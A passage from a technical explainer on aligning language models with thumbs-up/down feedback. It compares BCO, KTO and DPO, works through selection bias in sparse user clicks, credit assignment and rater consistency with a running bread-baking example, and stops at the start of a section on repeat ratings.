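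TAMER also predicts feedback, but a classifier allows for disagreement between raters, and one surprising label among thousands barely changes its predictions. However, it doesn't correct for changes in raters' threshold for approval. If approval of A fell from 62% to 50% during labelling, the classifier would learn a rate in between.

The zero point of the scores also depends on how the developer samples the data. Han and colleagues, who trained a classifier of this kind on heart reactions, raised the share of positive examples from about 0.1% to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from. This resampling adds about 4.7 to every score. The ranking stays the same, but σ(r) no longer gives the real chance of a reaction.

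Developers then have to choose whether to use the score or the approval probability as the reward. Suppose the penalty strength β is 1. With the scores 0.5 and −0.5 as rewards, the best policy answers with A 73% of the time, just as it does with comparison data. With the approval probabilities 0.62 and 0.38 as rewards, it answers with A only 56% of the time, because the logistic function shrinks the gap between the two rewards from 1 to 0.24.

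### BCO: the policy as its own classifier

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons through an implied reward, β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, do the same for approvals. Their method, BCO, puts the implied reward into the cross-entropy loss after subtracting a reference point, δ:

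- **Thumbs-up:** −log σ(r(x, y) − δ)
- **Thumbs-down:** −w(x) × log σ(δ − r(x, y))

BCO averages the thumbs-ups and the thumbs-downs separately and adds the two averages. The weight w(x) can be taken as 1 for the moment.

The formula for a thumbs-up has the same shape as the approval formula σ(u(x, y) − c), with δ in place of the threshold. The δ is necessary because a policy cannot make every response more probable. With β equal to 1, a policy that answers with A 73% of the time has implied rewards of 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. These differ by 1, as the utilities do, but the margins that explain the labels are 0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting a δ of −0.12 from each implied reward gives those margins.

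BCO estimates δ as the midpoint between the average implied reward of the approved responses and that of the disapproved ones. In this example the midpoint is −0.12, which is the correct δ. The method still works if raters become very lenient. With a threshold of −3, raters approve of A 98% of the time and of B 95%. Because BCO averages the two kinds of label separately, the few thumbs-downs count for as much in total as the many thumbs-ups, which has the same effect as moving the threshold back towards the middle. The midpoint is then −0.23, which is the correct δ for the rebalanced labels. BCO therefore allows for leniency, but a developer cannot infer the raters' true threshold from δ.

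Differences between prompts are harder to handle. On the burnt-loaf question, where no answer pleases anyone much, the margins are −1.5 and −2.5. The implied rewards of the best policy are still 0.38 and −0.62, since they depend only on the difference between the margins, so δ would have to be 1.88. No single δ works for both questions. A separate classifier doesn't have this problem, because it can give low scores to every answer about burnt loaves.

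The weight w(x) corrects for differences between prompts in the share of thumbs-ups. It is the probability that a label on prompt x is a thumbs-up divided by the probability that it is a thumbs-down, and Jung and colleagues estimate it with a small text model. Their example is a chatbot that writes well but codes badly, so most thumbs-ups come from writing prompts and most thumbs-downs from coding prompts. On the burnt-loaf question, about 13% of the labels are thumbs-ups, so each thumbs-down gets a weight of 0.15. After weighting, the burnt-loaf labels require a δ of −0.03, which is close enough to the original −0.12 that one value can be used for both questions.

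Jung and colleagues also prove that, for a pair of responses, the sum of the two cross-entropy terms is always greater than the DPO loss. Minimizing the sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. This bound can be far above the loss itself. With margins of 0.5 and −0.5, the sum is 0.95 and the DPO loss is 0.31, so the proof alone doesn't show that the two methods end up with the same policy.

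Their experiments are more persuasive about the two corrections. They converted UltraFeedback, a set of synthetic ratings, into approval labels by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. They then trained a small model and had GPT-4 judge its answers against those of GPT-3.5. The model's win rate was 12.2% with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with δ added, 14.8% with the weights added instead, and 16.2% with both.

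Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that when one kind of label far outnumbers the other, averaging a whole batch together makes δ drift towards the larger group. They instead keep a separate running average for each group and set δ to the midpoint of the two.

### KTO: the policy's average as the reference point

KTO appeared shortly before BCO and comes from a different line of thought. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less to them. KTO applies this to responses, with the following losses:

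- **Thumbs-up:** λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r(x, y) − z₀)))
- **Thumbs-down:** λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r(x, y))))

Here r(x, y) is log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), without the factor β, and the two λs are weights. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, which is the average of r over the policy's own responses. Like the average utility in COACH, it measures what the policy usually does. In the bread example, when the policy gives A 73% of the time and β is 1, z₀ is 0.11. The value of r is 0.27 above z₀ for A and 0.73 below it for B, which matches the advantages in the COACH table.

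Sampling new responses to compute z₀ would be slow, so the developers pair each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. The estimate is crude, but leaving z₀ out lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a test of math word problems, and by 3.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

BCO computes δ from the labels, but z₀ doesn't depend on how often raters approve, so the λs have to account for the approval rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the λs so that the thumbs-ups have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the thumbs-downs. This matters a lot when raters are lenient. If the threshold is −3 and both λs stay at 1, nearly every label pushes its response up. These pushes almost cancel, and the policy ends up answering with A only 52% of the time.

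### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) compared KTO with DPO by training seven models, ranging from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on three preference datasets and having GPT-4 judge the results. When the models were first trained to imitate good responses, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models. Part of KTO's lead arose because models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

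All of these labels were derived from pairwise comparisons. The researchers marked the preferred response in each comparison as desirable and the rejected one as undesirable, an assumption they call naive, so n comparisons became 2n labels. To check whether KTO benefited from having both responses in each pair, they kept only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a dataset of volunteers' conversations, which cut the training data by 72%. The model trained on this data beat its reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error are nearly four points each way, so the result suggests rough parity more than a win for KTO.

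The difference was larger on GSM8K. The model scored 53.5 when trained with KTO, 50.0 when trained with KTO on one response per prompt, and 40.0 when trained with DPO. But in the same year, Jung and colleagues found that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on Anthropic's preference data. The results depended so much on the dataset and the model that neither method was clearly better.

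A more recent test suggests that DPO and KTO perform about equally well. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) includes models trained with each method on the same pool of computer programs, each of which had passed or failed its tests. DPO used pairs of a passing and a failing program, and KTO used the same programs one at a time. KTO was ahead on five of the seven reported scores and DPO on two, and the largest gap was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the labels came from test results, they had little noise and did not depend on a person's threshold for approval.

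### Does KTO ignore noisy labels?

Ethayarajh and colleagues were surprised that KTO could match DPO with data they considered weaker. One of their explanations is that KTO ignores mislabelled examples. Let z be β(r(x, y) − z₀), the distance of a response from the reference point. The table shows how strongly a thumbs-up pushes z upwards under KTO's loss and under cross-entropy.

| z of a response with a thumbs-up | Push under KTO | Push under cross-entropy |
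|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At −4, the policy has learned to treat the response as very bad, but the user's label marks it as good. Cross-entropy updates the policy most on these examples, while KTO barely updates it. The small update is better if the user pressed the wrong button.

But a correct label on an unusual response looks the same as a mistaken label. Suppose the best answer to a baker's question is a blunt "your flour is too old", but the policy has learned from other examples that short answers are bad. KTO would ignore a thumbs-up on that answer, even though it could correct the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest a lower β and longer training to reduce it. They expect DPO to do better when the data are clean.

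The filter also has no effect at the start of training, when the policy is still identical to the starting policy. Every z is then zero, so wrong labels affect the policy as much as right ones. The filter doesn't help with ordinary disagreement either. In the bread example, 38% of raters disapprove of A, but A never gets far enough from the reference point for KTO to discount their disapprovals.

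With KTO, the 62% of raters who approve of A override the 38% who disapprove. If approvals and disapprovals have equal weight, KTO's average loss on A is 0.62 − 0.24 × σ(z), which keeps falling as z rises, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted approval rate is 62%. With enough training, a KTO policy would answer with A every time, while DPO and BCO would stop at 73%. This is an improvement if the 38% made mistakes, but it loses information if their disapproval reflects how close the two answers are.

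The researchers also prove that when raters contradict each other, DPO's best policy can favour the response that the minority prefers, while a KTO update moves towards the majority's choice. DPO also moves towards the majority's choice, and the minority's choice stays ahead only because of the penalty for leaving the starting policy. For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer the first of two responses, the starting policy gives it 30% of the time, and β is 1. DPO's best policy then gives it 39% of the time.

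Experiments give the argument some support. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's loss with a logarithmic one, the GSM8K score fell by 11 points, so the flattening does seem to matter. Yet Jung and colleagues got better results than KTO's with a logarithmic loss and a different reference point. *SeaPO* (2025) reports that after training on pairs in which both responses might be correct, DPO's results wavered while KTO's improved modestly. That fits the claim that KTO tolerates poor data, but it doesn't show that KTO does so by ignoring the wrong labels.

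### Labels made from comparisons

Han and colleagues tested reward models rather than policies. They took Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which raters had compared two responses to each prompt, and randomly kept one response from each pair. They labelled it 1 if the raters had preferred it and 0 if not. They trained a classifier on these single labels and a Bradley–Terry model on the intact pairs, then checked how often each picked the preferred response in unseen pairs. The classifier's accuracy was about 3% lower. The gap shrank with more training examples and became marginal above 100,000.

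This is encouraging for anyone with a large stock of thumbs, but labels made from comparisons are easier to learn from than real ones. The rater saw both responses, so the discarded response acted as the threshold for the one that stayed. In the bread example, with a real threshold of 0.5, the two kinds of label come out as follows:

| Response | Real approval | Label made from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
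| Dense bread, good answer (A) | 62% | 73% |
| Dense bread, vague answer (B) | 38% | 27% |
| Burnt loaf, good answer | 18% | 73% |
| Burnt loaf, vague answer | 8% | 27% |

Labels made from comparisons separate good answers from vague ones more sharply than chatbot users' reactions do, and they don't reflect how hard the question was or how strict the rater was. Half of them are ones and half are zeros, and every prompt has a label, whereas most chatbot messages get no reaction.

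They also distort the scores. A classifier trained on the third column learns a score of 1 for A and −1 for B. The gap between these scores is twice the true difference in utility, which pushes the policy too far towards A. Accuracy on unseen pairs doesn't reveal this because it depends only on the order of the scores, which is correct.

The same reservations apply to KTO's comparison with DPO, including the version with one response per prompt. Jung and colleagues' simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are a somewhat harder test, because they use a fixed cut-off of 5 and so still reflect how difficult each prompt is, but they also assume that everyone judges responses by the same standard.

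Han and colleagues raise another problem, which no split dataset reproduces. A real thumbs-up often comes at the end of a long conversation, and the user may be reacting to an earlier answer or to how their own questions steered the conversation. In a comparison, both responses follow the same conversation, so any difference in how the user judges them has to come from the responses. Han and colleagues trained their heart-reaction model on real clicks, but users reacted to one response at a time, so there are no matching comparisons to test the model against.

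## Which responses receive feedback at all

A paid rater has to choose between two responses to finish the task, so a developer who assigns 1,000 comparisons gets back close to 1,000 labels. A chatbot user who asks why their bread came out dense only wants the answer. Rating it with a thumbs up or thumbs down is optional, and most users don't do it.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks. Roughly 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People respond far more when someone asks them to. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations in a trial of a genetics assistant, because the researchers had made feedback part of the procedure.

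A low response rate is a problem because people who click differ from people who don't. It would be harmless if respondents were a random sample. If 80% of users were satisfied, for example, 200 randomly chosen labels would put the estimate within about 3 points of the true figure.

### When unhappy users click more

Suppose 1,000 people receive an answer and 800 are satisfied. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users click, the answer gets 8 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs. Only 29% of the clicks are positive, although 80% of users are satisfied and every click is honest. With ten times as many users and the same click rates, the share would still be 29%.

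The distortion has a simple form on the log-odds scale that reward models use. Write r₊ for the click rate of satisfied users and r₋ for that of dissatisfied users. Then:

log-odds that a click is positive = (u(x, y) − c) + log(r₊ / r₋)

Here the last term is log(0.1), or −2.3, so the data look as if every rater's threshold had risen by 2.3. The positive share falls from 62% to 14% for response A and from 38% to 6% for response B, but A stays one unit ahead of B in log-odds.

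That holds only if the ratio of click rates is the same for both responses. Suppose B's reassuring tone makes dissatisfied users reluctant to mark it down, so they click 2% of the time instead of 10%. B's positive share is then 23%, higher than A's.

Delighted users may also click more than others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that users who give this feedback are self-selected and may over-represent both very helpful and very problematic conversations. A mostly positive set of clicks is therefore just as hard to interpret. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's clicks are thumbs-ups. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, 80% of users were satisfied. The share of satisfied users rises to about 98% if dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to click, and falls to about 67% if satisfied users were twice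 as likely.

### Silence as a label

A developer could try to use the other 972 people in the example. Counting their silence as disapproval gives a satisfaction rate of 0.8%, and counting it as approval gives 98%. The true rate is 80%, and either rule would come close to the true rate only by luck.

Studies interpret missing feedback differently. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as a zero. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, study a learner that gets feedback only when its current model is inadequate, so silence means the model is good enough. They also consider users who flag an error without giving the right answer. With k possible answers, this can multiply the number of rounds needed by about k log k, which is a very large factor when the answer is a paragraph of text, because there are so many possible paragraphs.

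Labelling silence as disapproval lowers the average and also shrinks the differences between responses. The chance of a thumbs-up becomes the approval rate times r₊, which is 0.62% for A and 0.38% for B. The ranking is still right, but the difference in log-odds falls from 1 to 0.5. When clicks are this rare, the log-odds almost equal the logarithm of the approval rate, which can rise only a little once most people approve. For two good answers with approval rates of 97% and 92%, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.05. A reward model trained this way distinguishes bad answers from decent ones much better than decent ones from excellent ones.

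Upsampling is a milder distortion. Han and colleagues raised the share of positives from 0.1% to 10%, which multiplies the odds of a positive by 111 and so adds log(111), or about 4.7, to every score. Because every score shifts by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and subtracting 4.7 from each score restores the original rates.

There is no such constant to subtract when click rates differ between responses. If satisfied users click 1% of the time on A but 2% on the warmer B, then A earns a thumbs-up from 0.62% of users and B from 0.76%. B would overtake A with 1.65 times A's click rate. Click rates also differ by topic. If satisfied users click on 1% of birthday poems and 0.1% of computer programs, a poem that pleases 60% of people scores far above a program that pleases 90%.

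Tone is a bigger concern than topic when training a policy. A topic's click rate adds nearly the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, so it hardly affects which response the policy chooses. But tone varies between responses to the same prompt, so training moves the policy towards whichever tone attracts clicks.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate whether a user who gave no feedback liked the response. Their signal is an action such as copying an answer, which they assume happens only if the user likes the response and is also disposed to act. One network estimates the probability that the user likes the response, and another estimates the probability that they are disposed to act. Suppose these estimates for A are 62% and 1%. If the user does nothing, the chance that they liked A is still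 62%, so the method counts the silence as 0.62 of a positive label and 0.38 of a negative one. If the second estimate were 90% instead, silence would lower the chance that they liked A to 14%.

To test this, they hid the ratings in three public datasets behind simulated user actions. On UltraFeedback, a model that treated silence as disapproval explained 15% of the variation in the hidden labels, while their model explained 52%. This measure penalises errors in the overall level as well as in the ranking, so part of the gain might come from a constant shift. But policies trained on their corrected safety scores also gave safer answers according to a language-model judge, which suggests the ranking improved too.

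Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are right. That condition is hard to meet because the logs contain only the product of the approval and action rates. An approval rate of 62% with an action rate of 1% produces as many clicks as 31% with 2%, so telling them apart requires information other than the clicks.

### Why the clicks cannot correct themselves

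Thumbs-downs add a second number for the developer to work with, but also a second unknown click rate. All three of these situations produce 8 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs from 1,000 users:

| Users who are satisfied | Click rate if satisfied | Click rate if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 29% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe this problem as two equations in three unknowns and measure how much error it causes. They took 20,000 UltraFeedback responses and counted a GPT-4 score of 7 or more out of 10 as a satisfied user. A program grouped the prompts into 18 topics and discarded about half, which fit no topic. Of the remaining responses, 62% counted as satisfactory. They then simulated clicks, with satisfied users in each topic clicking at a rate between 2% and 12% and dissatisfied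 users clicking one to ten times as often.

| Method | Estimate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the clicks | 26% | 36 |
| Reweight topics by their share of all traffic | 36% | 26 |
| Estimate one pair of click rates for all topics | 85% | 22 |
| Estimate separate click rates for each topic | 30% | 32 |
| The same, with outside knowledge of click rates | 55% | 8 |

Reweighting corrects for topics that attract more clicks, but not for unhappy users clicking more within a topic. The third method accounts for this but overcorrects, because it assumes the same rates for different topics. The fourth method has the right structure, but there is too little information to estimate its parameters.

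The last method adds the loose assumptions that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users click about 2.5 times as often. It assumes nothing definite about quality. Its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. Such intervals contained the true value in all 50 repeat simulations, but they were typically 40 points wide, so a developer would learn little from them about whether last month's update helped.

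The test also favored the method, because the assumed 7% is exactly the middle of the range that the simulator drew from. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to click, the correction was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. With the strongest bias they tried, the correction was off by 13 points and the plain average by 43.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers estimate click rates from a dashboard by assuming that about half of users are satisfied. For the 28 clicks above, that assumption leads to the second row of the first table, and to an estimate of 50% when the truth is 80%. They argue that the assumptions are loose enough to absorb such errors, but if they are that loose, the answer comes mostly from the assumptions. Their better suggestion is to check the estimate against a small set of conversations that people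 have labelled. If the developer picks those conversations at random, the labels measure satisfaction without any guess about who clicks.

### What a reaction is about

Suppose the baker asks four questions. The third reply contains a wrong oven temperature, the fourth corrects it, and the baker clicks thumbs-up. The baker may be approving of the correction or the whole conversation, or may be in a good mood because the bread finally rose. The problem of deciding which replies to credit is called credit assignment.

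The simplest method is to reward the whole conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes a common version, in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt's final reward, minus the average, applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt. If two attempts out of four succeed, every reply in those two becomes more likely, including one that gives the wrong temperature. If all four succeed, nothing changes. Rewarding only the last reply gives no credit to an earlier question that made the correction possible.

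A developer could instead compare several replies at every turn, but each reply leads to a different conversation. Four alternatives at each of five turns make 1,024 conversations, and *MICA* (2026) rejects the approach because of this exponential growth. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply according to the change in a simulated user's emotional state after it, but developers cannot read a real user's emotional state directly.

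The nearest substitute for a thumbs rating is the user's next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each message and assigned the result to the preceding reply. This gave a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as thumbs ratings did, and the classifier matched human labels 75% of the time. But this signal has its own selection bias, with about seven negative messages for every positive one. The researchers suggest that users have to complain to get a better answer but have no need to write anything when they are satisfied.

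Mood is another difficulty, and Nam and colleagues name stress and personality as influences on what people write. A bad mood can cancel out when a user compares two responses, but not when they react to one. Moods unrelated to the responses average out over many users. But if people who ask about tax returns are usually in a bad mood, good answers about tax will look bad.

### What users notice and language models miss

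Written complaints can contain the reason for the user's dissatisfaction, which a thumbs rating cannot, but whether that helps is disputed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used a stronger model to write two replacements for each response that had drawn a complaint, one with the complaint as input and one from scratch. On conversations from the LMSYS dataset, a reward model scored the version informed by the complaint higher only 19% of the time. This rose to 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint.

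Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the judges are at fault. They took answers to 500 hard questions and had a model plant an error in each, in four different ways, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Because they knew the error, they could check whether a revision fixed it. They also collected 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs, excluding requests that reflected one user's taste, such as asking for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. A larger and a smaller model then revised each answer with and without the feedback.

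| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Even a bare statement that something was wrong, the closest thing here to a thumbs-down, raised the success rate on planted errors by 3 points for the larger model and 10 points for the smaller one.

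The researchers next had a strong language model judge which revision was better, counting only cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. For the larger model's revisions, the judge chose the fixed answer 55% of the time with planted errors and 34% with real complaints. It did better on the smaller model's revisions, at 81% and 54%. Judges seem to miss errors they could not have fixed themselves. When the larger model acted as judge, it was right 88% of the time on questions where it could repair the answer unaided, and 72% on those where it needed feedback.

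"Can not detect" is too strong, however, because when given an original answer and its corrupted copy, the judge picked the original at least 96% of the time. It made mistakes when two revisions differed in many ways at once, and revisions made without feedback tended to change style more than substance. The results on real complaints are also uncertain. A language model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its agreement with human checkers was 0.24 for real complaints, compared with 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study did not train a model on the feedback, so it shows that complaints contain useful information, but not how much of it a model would learn through training.

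A language model's ratings could make up for missing user feedback and would cover every response, but they would be least reliable on the errors that only users had noticed.

### Selection in paid comparisons

Paying raters takes away their choice of whether to respond. The developer still chooses the prompts, the pairs and the raters.

Prompts from different sources produce different feedback. The LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors test models by ranking two anonymous answers. Liu and colleagues found more edge cases and vague tasks in LMSYS than in WildChat, a set of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models for everyday use. The prompts that drew praise were of higher quality than average in WildChat but of the lowest quality in LMSYS, where many came from users who praised the model to coax it into breaking its rules. A developer who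 pays for careful comparisons on one set of prompts can't assume the results apply to the other.

The current policy usually generates the pairs of responses that raters compare. If it never writes "your flour is too old", no rater can prefer that answer, however good it is.

Raters differ from users too. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow written guidelines, which may not match what ordinary users care about. Suppose 70% of the chatbot's users are experienced bakers who prefer A 73% of the time, and 30% are beginners who prefer it 27% of the time. Across all users, A wins 59% of comparisons. If the developer hires only experienced bakers as raters, A wins 73%, even though every pair gets a label.

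The prompts that raters judge can also depend on who the raters are. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* lists user-specific factors among the things that confound preference data. If beginners ask most of the questions about dense bread and experts most of those about sourdough, a reward model may attribute a preference for long answers to the topic when it comes from the people asking. A developer can break that link by assigning prompts at random to paid raters, but not to users who bring their own questions. The developer can also weight the labels to match the mix of users. If beginners are 10% of raters but 30% of users, each beginner's label should count about 3.9 times as much as an experienced baker's. This is possible only if the developer has hired some beginners.

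## How consistent human judgements are

Hiring the right mix of raters doesn't guarantee steady labels. A different beginner might have preferred the other answer about dense bread, and so might the same beginner on another day. Researchers measure consistency in three ways:

- **Agreement between raters:** two people judge the same item.
- **Agreement with oneself:** one person judges the same item twice, some time apart.
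- **Agreement between formats:** people judge the same responses singly and in pairs, and the researchers check whether both formats favour the same response.

These rates can look alarmingly low even when raters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, so the chance that two independent comparisons match (both A or both B) is:

0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61

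Two approval signals on A match only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips, whether they come from two raters with the same utilities or from one rater on two occasions.

None of these rates measures accuracy. A reward model that always predicts A would be correct in about 73% of comparisons, although the raters agree with each other only 61% of the time. High agreement may only mean that raters share a mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark, yes or no, whether model-written texts contained various kinds of error. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a second batch, the researchers labelled 300 texts themselves and found that crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, especially in texts written to sound assertive.

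Comparing raters with experts comes closer to measuring accuracy, if the experts are right. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) puts the consistency between human annotators and domain experts at about 70%.

### Direct comparisons and converted scores

People who compare two things might score each one in their heads and then check which score is higher. If so, a developer could collect the scores and work out the comparisons from them without losing anything, and would also learn the size of each difference.

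Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They ran seven tasks with 100 subjects each, and randomly gave each subject a scoring or a comparison version. They converted the scores into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error. The times are median seconds to finish a task.

| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted scores | Time, comparisons | Time, scores |
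|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 | 342 |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 | 181 |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 | 525 |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 | 305 |
| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 | 134 |
| Rating image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 | 185 |

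Direct comparisons had fewer errors and took less time than scoring in all seven tasks, so people don't seem to compare items by scoring each one first. Part of the time saved may come from asking for one choice instead of two numbers.

Comparisons helped less on the tasks that most resemble judging a chatbot. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" there means the rate at which subjects disagreed with each other, and comparisons reduced it by only 2 and 5 points. The big improvements came from estimating circles and distances, which do have correct answers. The subjects also gave numerical scores rather than yes-or-no judgements. Approving something requires fewer fine distinctions than estimating a distance in miles, so it might be quicker and steadier, but the experiment didn't test that.

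Fewer errors per answer don't settle which format is better overall, because a number can carry more information than a choice. Shah and colleagues therefore compare the errors that remain after combining many answers. Suppose raters give n answers about d items, spread evenly. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the noise in a score and σ_o the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison, both normally distributed. For large n, the average squared error per item, using the best possible method on the hardest case, is:

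- **Scores:** d × σ_c² / n
- **Comparisons:** between 0.0008 × κ × d × σ_o² / n and (5 / κ²) × d × σ_o² / n

Here κ is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the items' true values spread out relative to the noise. Both errors shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, so which format has the smaller error depends on the noise.

The theorem gives only a loose idea of how much noise in scores makes comparisons the better choice. Comparisons are certain to be better only if σ_c is at least nine times σ_o, and scores are certain to be better only if σ_c is below about a seventieth of σ_o. The theorem doesn't settle which is better between those limits. The researchers advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. That works for distances between cities, but there is no known answer to which reply about bread a user should prefer.

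### When the two formats pick different winners

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human judgements on 500 pairs of responses from a small language model. One group of thirteen crowdworkers rated responses individually from 1 to 7, and another group of thirteen compared the responses in each pair, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements on each item and turned the ratings into comparisons, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied. They report that the ratings and the direct comparisons disagreed for 58% of pairs.

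That sounds as if most preferences depend on how the developer asks, but the breakdown is less dramatic:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27% |
| Tie in both formats | 13% |
| Tie in one format only | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

About three quarters of the disagreement between the two formats comes from pairs where one produced a winner and the other a tie. Ties are common with ratings because people used only part of the scale, rating about 80% of responses above 4. When both formats produced a winner, the winner was the same 66% of the time.

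The 58% also depends on a strict scoring rule. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between raters on the comparisons, they gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 63%. The same rule also gives 63% agreement between the two formats, so switching format changed the outcome about as much as switching rater did. This comparison is rough, because the first figure is based on one rater and a majority of three, while the second is based on two groups of three. The second figure also includes differences between people, because different people used the two formats.

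Approvals would do worse on the strict rule because they produce even more ties. A rater who judges the two bread answers separately gives both the same verdict 47% of the time. Approvals and comparisons would then disagree in 68% of cases, including 47 percentage points from ties, even though both come from the same utilities.

Some reversals probably reflect a change in what people pay attention to. In one example, the people comparing responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. But there is little evidence about the direction of this change, and the researchers' abstract describes the opposite tendency, with density helping in ratings and accuracy mattering more in comparisons. When the researchers asked for ratings of both responses side by side, these also disagreed with the separate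 ratings in 58% of pairs, so disagreement can be that common even when both judgements are ratings.

The format can also affect which model looks better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human judges then evaluated the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared responses directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points over picking at random, and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When the judges rated responses singly, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons could conclude that comparisons are far better without learning that the advantage disappears under ratings.

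### Lenient and strict raters

The best way to compare formats is to have the same people use both. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 specialists in Chinese painting. Each panel of five judged 50 paintings of one type, such as landscapes. The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs on the same qualities.

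The experts agreed more when they compared pairs of paintings than when they scored each painting. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone produces the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. All five experts gave the same verdict on 42% of pairs when they compared them directly, and on 29% when the researchers converted their scores into comparisons. The experts did the scoring first, so their familiarity with the paintings may explain some of the difference.

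The gap is partly due to some experts scoring more leniently than others. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, though part of that difference may come from the paintings, since the panels saw different ones. The experts also used the scale very differently, with scores of 1 or 5 making up between 10% and 81% of an expert's total. They varied this much even though Zhao and colleagues had shown everyone reference paintings for each score and kept them on screen throughout. Ordinary chatbot users get no reference answers before clicking thumbs-up, so they are unlikely to rate more uniformly.

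Differences in leniency alone can make approvals look unreliable. The strict and lenient raters from the earlier example, with thresholds of 1.5 and −0.5, approve of the good bread answer 38% and 82% of the time. Their verdicts on it match only 42% of the time, less often than coin flips would, while their comparisons of A and B still match 61% of the time. A developer who saw only the approvals might think the two raters wanted different things.

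Comparing paintings in pairs doesn't remove every personal habit. Some of the experts never called a tie, while one did so for about a quarter of pairs. Every expert also chose the painting labelled A more than half the time, with rates from 53% to 70%. This may reflect a bias towards one side of the screen or the way the researchers arranged the pairs. The experts also spent about 108 hours on comparisons and only 7 on scores, because 50 paintings make a lot of pairs.

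### The same rater, asked again

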